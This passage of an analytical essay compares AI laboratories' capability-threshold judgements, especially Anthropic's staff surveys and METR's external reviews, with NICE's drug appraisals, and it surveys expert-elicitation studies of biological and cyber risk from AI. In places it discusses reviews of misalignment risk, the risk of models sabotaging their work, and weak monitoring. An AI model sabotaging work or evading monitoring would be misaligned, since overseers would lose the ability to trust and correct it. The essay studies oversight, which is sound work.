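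Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. Those two bodies have to approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic therefore fills two roles that NICE separates, those of the company that submits a drug and the committee that judges it.

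### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed release with the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

The relevant threshold was for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the tests concentrated on biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the testing report released with the model, describes many of them. Testers ran trials to see whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. They also had experts probe it for dangerous answers, set it long virology tasks and tried to get it to design DNA that would evade DNA sellers' screening.

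After all this, Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 gave the kind of help the threshold describes, but could not rule it out. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, according to the same card. The ASL-3 measures include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model.

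This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful case. If Opus 4 was harmless, the extra safeguards wasted some money and kept some biologists from getting answers to legitimate questions. If it was dangerous, releasing it with ordinary safeguards could have led to a great many deaths. NICE tells its committees to weigh the consequences of each mistake in much the same way, and Anthropic did some of this weighing in advance by adopting a rule that treats doubt as a reason for more protection.

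### Asking the staff

Anthropic had another threshold at the time, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have to identify the ways the model might pursue goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them.

Testing whether a model had crossed a capability threshold became difficult because models soon got nearly full marks on most of the relevant tests. A test that every new model passes cannot show how much more the newest one can do. Anthropic increasingly turned to people who used the models at work, and the Claude 4 card lists an "internal model use survey" among the assessments.

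In September 2025, a few technical staff at Anthropic each spent more than two hours trying Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their own research tasks. They took notes and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic then asked seven researchers whether the model could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher. All seven said no, though one thought it had roughly doubled their own productivity.

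Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass if most survey respondents thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most put the speed-up below threefold. There were 18 respondents, so the model could still have passed if eight of them had said it could already do the job.

The best-documented survey concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026). Most of the details come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model could be a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

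Eleven of the 16 people gave that answer. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

That was not quite right. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

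Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. When the extra safeguard is a report, a company can provide it anyway and avoid relying heavily on a doubtful survey.

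### The survey compared with the health protocol

Anthropic surveyed enough people to meet the Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol's minimum of five experts, and only five to seven answered for the two antibiotics that NICE valued. METR called the small sample a minor weakness. The larger weakness is that the respondents all work at the same company, and surveying 60 Anthropic researchers would not have fixed that. They know the same models, hear the same internal results and have an employer with a launch planned. Under the protocol, organisers can accept some conflicts of interest but should look for experts with varied backgrounds. Researchers at universities or rival laboratories could have used the model for a few weeks and answered the same question.

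The survey's wording was also leading. Anthropic headed the survey with the name of the threshold and told staff that their answers were one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed it. The table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could anchor people towards understating the model's capabilities. The MRC protocol calls for a pilot, which might have revealed the problem.

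Following up only the five higher answers was a worse mistake, although METR classed it as minor and saw no sign that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. Suppose four of the 16 respondents had misread the question, two answering too high and two too low. Following up only the high answers would correct the first two errors and leave the two that make the model look safer. The antibiotic team also set aside answers it found implausible, but it published the results with and without them.

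The question was hard to answer because nobody had seen a model replace a colleague. An organiser who followed the health protocol would ask about something closer to experience, such as how many tasks the model would finish without help out of the last 20 that new researchers completed. Somebody could later check the answers by giving the model those tasks.

METR's 2025 trial gave it a particular reason to doubt general impressions. Experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Programmers who can't tell whether a current tool helps them will struggle to predict what an improved version could do in three months.

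The answer options caused the biggest loss of information. The linear pool, which averages people's probabilities, would give 1% if all 16 people had privately put the chance at 1%, and 45% if they had all put it at 45%. Anthropic would have reported the same result in both cases, that everyone thought it unlikely. Yet a company might reasonably carry on at 1% and stop to prepare at 45%. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage, which would have taken no extra effort.

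Anthropic reported its method about as well as many drug companies do. It published the number of people, the initial split and that it had followed up, whereas only four of 23 companies in the review of NICE submissions described their method at all. But METR got the wording of the questions privately, so readers of the system card could not have spotted most of these problems.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence beyond Anthropic's original report, including its own tests and the absence of any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR (2026) published the review in May, about three months after the model's release. Some of the evidence that reassured METR existed only because the model was already in public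 use, so Anthropic could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model.

### Changing the threshold, then crossing it

The threshold for automated research moved repeatedly while Anthropic was measuring its models against it:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits the threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
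| February 2026 | It defines the speed-up as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2026 | It explains that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | It rules out a crossing while the overall pace is steady or slowing |

To illustrate the last change, suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to the old pace. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but this would not cross the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue without accelerating.

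That is a fair argument, but the timing was awkward. The new wording took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as they stood on 15 July. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result, but it settled a doubtful case in favour of "not crossed" a week before the date of its self-assessment. British ministers also raised NICE's threshold while appraisals were pending, but unlike Anthropic they had not made the products being assessed.

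By autumn the argument was more about measurements of progress than staff opinions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A larger METR study, published the same day (5 November), estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

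The central estimate was right at the threshold of 2, and the range extended well to either side. Cotra, who had not seen the confidential evidence, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She estimated that researchers must by then be getting about ten times as much done, and noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of 12. The similarity of the two figures is encouraging, but she calls her own very uncertain, and METR's trial gave reason to distrust impressions like the staff's.

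On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it said in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

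Even so, Anthropic had changed how it treated doubt. In May 2025 it had to show that a model was far from the threshold, so an uncertain assessment led to stronger safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, a model crosses the automated research threshold if Anthropic determines that it has, so Mythos 5.2 was treated as below the threshold after an uncertain assessment.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now commits to a delay mainly when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures. In other cases, it has plans for security, for logging everything that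 happens in its AI development and for testing Claude's behaviour, and it may still choose to pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, uses two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, a model has High capability if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

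A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI has treated models as High capability without being sure that they met the threshold. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. As with Opus 4, the company added the safeguards without establishing whether either model had crossed the threshold.

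Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Its distinctive feature is a set of early-warning tests that trigger an alert before a model reaches a critical level. Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on a test, scores have been rising by five points a month, and testers run the test every four months. An alert at 60 would leave just enough time, because scores would rise by 20 points between tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

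An alert lets a company respond usefully to an ambiguous result, but its value depends on how accurately the company estimates the speed at which models improve. If progress doubles to ten points a month, the model in the example will cross the threshold two months before the testers return.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the line | Capability threshold | High or Critical capability | Critical capability level |
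| Response to doubt | Stronger safeguards for Opus 4 in 2025; a judgement by the company for automated research in 2026 | Has treated models as High as a precaution | An alert below the line leads to more tests and preparation |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by a staff group | Governance bodies inside Google |

All three companies write and revise their own frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. In its 2025 rewrite, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it formally tracks. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation that September. The two laboratories moved in opposite directions on closely related dangers within six months, and neither needed outside agreement.

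### Who checks the judgements

METR has become the main outside reader of Anthropic's risk reports. Its three reviews of 2026 that bear on the thresholds ran under different terms:

| Published | Subject | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
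| November | Automated research, August report and a separate study | Redaction only | Most of the evidence METR found most informative in the study |

METR's October review is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. METR's best guess was that low was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

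This agreement is fragile because models become more capable every few months. METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. On 15 October, five days before their review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom American bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require redactions, which it said would be narrow.

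In its study three weeks later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could state its main conclusions freely but had to redact most of its best evidence, because Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic is probably right, since the best evidence that a company has sped up its research is likely to show how it did so. NICE also keeps some company information confidential, but this is mostly prices, and the clinical reasoning stays public. In METR's study, the redactions cover the evidence for the finding itself, so outsiders have to trust METR.

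METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. If METR had not had that right, readers would not have known how much was missing.

OpenAI announced a similar scheme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

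Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules for formal reviewers exclude financial interests, family and romantic relationships and shared homes, but not friendships.

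METR has so far behaved better than this criticism would predict. It criticized the staff survey while Anthropic could still veto its review, and in November it reported that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. It can also compare more widely than any one laboratory would allow, because it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But Gyges is right about METR's limited authority. The external assessment group that checks a drug company's submission works for NICE, and the company cannot dismiss it.

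Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. The rule can therefore compel review of a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, but not of a finding that it hasn't, even though a mistake in the latter could let a dangerous model through. The trust can fill this gap by requesting a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

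Developers that sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model with systemic risk, whatever their own tests find. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The developer still picks the evaluators and decides what to conclude from their results.

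### Why laboratories want discretion

Anthropic argues on practical grounds that nobody can write good tests far in advance. In 2024 it dropped a rule that tied its thresholds to tests fixed beforehand, because such tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The history of the automated research threshold supports this argument. Models outgrew the tests within about a year, and a company bound to them would have had to either declare that a model had crossed the threshold when nobody believed it had, or rewrite the rule.

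Its other argument is that if one careful company stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the February rewrite, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, and added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so the earlier versions were never as binding as they looked.

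The competitive argument supports flexibility about what a company does after its model crosses a threshold, but not about whether the model has crossed it. A company could say that its model has crossed the threshold and that it will continue because its rivals are continuing. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge significant risks even when other companies' models also pose them, and in its November announcement the company admitted a crossing without stopping.

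Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors have little to check a company against, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that standards will never develop if the evidence stays hidden and everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Health economists could criticise the antibiotic committee's multipliers and suggest a better method because NICE had published each step. Few people can do the same when the main evidence for a laboratory's decision is a confidential survey or a redacted measurement.

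Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that outside bodies should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### Can an outsider contest a finding?

Outsiders have no right to make a laboratory reconsider its finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. None of the three frameworks provides anything like NICE's appeal panel.

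People inside Anthropic have more options. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic must investigate these reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and tell its board about them every quarter. But a poor judgement about a threshold is not necessarily a breach, because the policy gives that judgement to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

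The law gives outsiders some indirect ways to challenge a laboratory's decision. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A claim that "none of the participants" thought a model had crossed a threshold might in theory be such a statement, if it were false and important enough. In Europe, the scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger, and companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer. In each case a public authority decides whether to act, and a member of the public who thinks the laboratory was wrong can only try to persuade that authority.

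METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey came closest to a successful appeal. METR found a factual error, which Anthropic was expected to correct. But while a NICE appeal panel can send a case back, METR could not require Anthropic to run the survey again with neutral wording and a full range of probabilities.

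## Formal surveys of experts on AI risk and AI thresholds

Researchers outside the laboratories have mostly asked experts for probabilities, which Anthropic did not do in its staff survey, and some have surveyed much larger and more varied groups. In a few cases, the answers can already be checked.

### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it described as the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

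Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had gained a particular capability, and the institute tried 13 such assumptions. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
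|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell made-to-order genetic material to check their customers and orders. Based on the median estimates, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

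Capability thresholds usually lack this kind of estimate. Figures of 0.3% and 1.5% let a critic dispute the estimated risk separately from the limit a laboratory or government sets.

### Two errors in opposite directions

The institute also asked when AI would reach these capabilities. Most experts expected this between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the top virologists by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

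The forecasts in a later survey by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, erred in the opposite direction. The survey concerned a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

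| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group had about 76 people, so these results mean that roughly five succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the study could have missed a modest benefit from AI, but the typical forecast of 27% would have meant about 20 successes.

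The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the worst forecasts. This is weak evidence against the Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol's ranking of subject knowledge above skill with probabilities, because the groups were small and the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions that the trial had answered, more than the ten required by Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts. The top fifth included ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, but no virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But all 12 questions were about one trial, so someone who misjudged novices in general would have got many of them wrong. Twelve questions about unrelated events would be a better test.

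The two errors are compatible, since AI answered difficult written questions years before the experts expected but gave novices less practical help than predicted. A threshold based on the virology test would have applied from April 2025. The models in the trial would not have crossed a threshold based on what novices could do in a laboratory, but those models were more than a year old by late 2026, and the trial provides little evidence about their successors.

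### What the errors mean for a threshold

Forecasts of when a capability will arrive are a poor basis for a timetable, at least where somebody can measure the capability directly. Suppose a government had decided in early 2025 to require stronger safeguards once AI matched the top virologists. If it had relied on the experts' forecasts, it would have aimed to have the rules ready by about 2030, about five years too late. Testing each new model would have shown within months that it had to act.

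An error about timing also affects the estimate of risk. Imagine an expert who thought there was only a 5% chance that AI would match the virologists soon enough to affect the risk in 2028. The expert puts the annual risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.24% if it does not, so the overall forecast is:

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% ≈ 0.3%

Once the test results arrive, the 5% becomes 100% and the forecast rises to 1.5%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about epidemics. Anyone still relying on the 0.3% is then using a figure that is, by the expert's own reasoning, a fifth of what it should be.

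The later survey gives regulators a reason to be cautious about simply using the 1.5%. The institute ran it after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median forecast for a similar kind of outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The respondents were different from the first panel, and some may not have heard about o3. Others may have expected better safeguards, or thought that a written test mattered less than the first panel had assumed. A conditional forecast can go out of date when the condition comes true, so a regulator should ask the question again at that point.

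Asking again after the trial did help. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved much closer together. Respondents also said how a future trial would change their estimates. The median would be 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. A regulator could define a threshold by trial results like these and commission the trial.

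Another problem with these figures is that they are medians. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Suppose five experts answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the linear pool in the MRC protocol would give the average, about 1.3%. If the government had set its limit at 1%, the risk would be acceptable using the median but not the average.

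Neither the average nor the median is always the right way to combine experts' estimates. One careless answer of 5% can dominate an average if the other answers are much lower, while a median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. The organisers should choose between them before seeing the answers and publish enough data for readers to calculate the other.

### Modelling AI-enabled cybercrime

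SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has used expert judgements to estimate the damage from cybercrime. It began with one step of an attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked how likely a criminal group that had already broken into a large company was to create working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI.

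The researchers showed the experts five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a standard test for AI models. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest their AI could solve. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, answering before and after a discussion, and had 15 minutes per puzzle.

SaferAI invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The rest thought the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

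The experts had worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, the final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group thought that an AI able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought that real attacks were much messier than puzzles. The average of the five answers is 48%, a figure none of the experts gave. The disagreement shows a need to study whether people who solve puzzles with AI also do better at realistic attacks.

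SaferAI's full model came out in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, the expected yearly loss is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the chance of success by 50% and the damage per success by 10%, the loss rises to about $238 million, even though no single change is dramatic. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overestimates every factor by 30% will overestimate the loss almost threefold.

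The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The researchers then combined the distributions with equal weights, as the MRC protocol recommends.

The human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because that scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other scenarios, SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

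On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The average loss was also higher than at least three-quarters of the outcomes simulated from the human estimates, so a minority of very costly outcomes accounted for much of it.

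In the models, AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected loss fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but the method may explain part of that decrease. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If a simulated expert raises the usual cost to $1.2 million but leaves out the $20 million case, the average drops to $1.2 million, and AI seems to have made the attack less harmful. The researchers noticed that their simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original data.

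Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

### A panel of 272 experts

A much larger study covered AI risks in general. In late 2025, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three anonymous rounds. The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm and could revise them after seeing other people's answers and reasons.

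The highest level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The panel estimated that if governments and companies carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing such harm within five years. It put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical countermeasures, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

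These numbers are hard to use for setting a threshold. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and a pandemic that kills a million people count as equally catastrophic, and a reader cannot tell which an expert had in mind. The figures may also be too high when taken together. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be 71%, even with countermeasures. The risks overlap a great deal, so the total would be lower. Still, people who consider 24 dangers one at a time may assign each a higher probability than if they had to divide a single total among them.

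Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is better evidence of which risks worry experts most and who they think should act. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable.

### Who should set the thresholds?

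Probabilities cannot settle how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a study of those questions, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. In autumn 2024, 166 of them rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

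| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular arrangement in the survey is to let each developer set its own capability thresholds, as California and New York do. The most popular arrangement also differs from the British system for medicines, in which ministers now set the price of a QALY.

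Respondents worried most about conflicts of interest. The statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, second only to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Respondents also agreed strongly that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They wanted accredited third parties to check whether a system had crossed a threshold (1.28) more than they wanted companies to do it (0.79). They still wanted AI companies to contribute to setting thresholds (1.12), more than they wanted the general public to (0.66).

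The respondents disagreed most about compute. Private-sector respondents were slightly against using compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer examination (−0.17), while other respondents were in favour (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less keen on making companies notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). One would expect these gaps if people's interests affect their answers, although people in companies may also know more about what such rules cost.

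An open consultation on the OECD's website drew 45 participants. Of those who discussed compute thresholds, most (26) thought they should be used alongside other kinds of threshold. Several people liked the idea of thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, but one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The survey included no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which Schuett and colleagues admit may have nudged respondents towards them. The ratings also show only which arrangements specialists would regard as legitimate, and a survey of the people who bear the risk might produce different results.

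### The studies against the health protocol

The table compares the six studies with the main requirements of the MRC protocol.

| Study | Selection | Training | Observable quantity | Individual answers | Pooling | Published distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic risk | Good | Not in summary | Yes, but too rare to check | Yes | Median | Medians with intervals |
| Laboratory trial | Good | None reported | Yes | Yes | Median | Medians and some quartiles |
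| Malware pilot | Varied but small | Short warm-up | Loosely defined | Yes, then discussion | Average | Individual best guesses |
| Cybercrime model | Nine of 43 approached | None reported | In principle, but criminals hide the data | Yes, for the human panel | Linear pool | Yes |
| 24 AI risks | Large and broad | Written guidance | No, mixes many harms | Yes, three rounds | Average of distributions | Yes, with open data |
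| Threshold survey | Large and broad | Definitions only | No, asks for opinions | Yes | Average rating | Share giving each rating |

Most of the studies did well on selection and individual answers, and all of them reported more than Anthropic did about its staff survey. The clearest gap is in training. Training might not have prevented the large errors, since the MRC project's students remained overconfident after it. But it would probably have caught some misunderstandings, such as those through which the malware pilot lost two of its seven complete sets of answers.

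Of the six, only the laboratory trial has let researchers compare the main forecast with a measured result. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, summarise a workshop of 22 specialists who saw the lack of measured results as a general difficulty, because the catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened. They suggest checking parts of a model against trials, much as Active Site's trial allows. They also warn that it is circular to use AI models as simulated experts on the danger from AI models.

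No regulator or laboratory appears to have based a threshold or a determination on any of these results. Demand for such work may come from the EU's code of practice, which asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on any. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them with independent information. NICE already divides the work this way between drug companies and its external assessment groups.

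## An AI threshold decision worked through under NICE's rules

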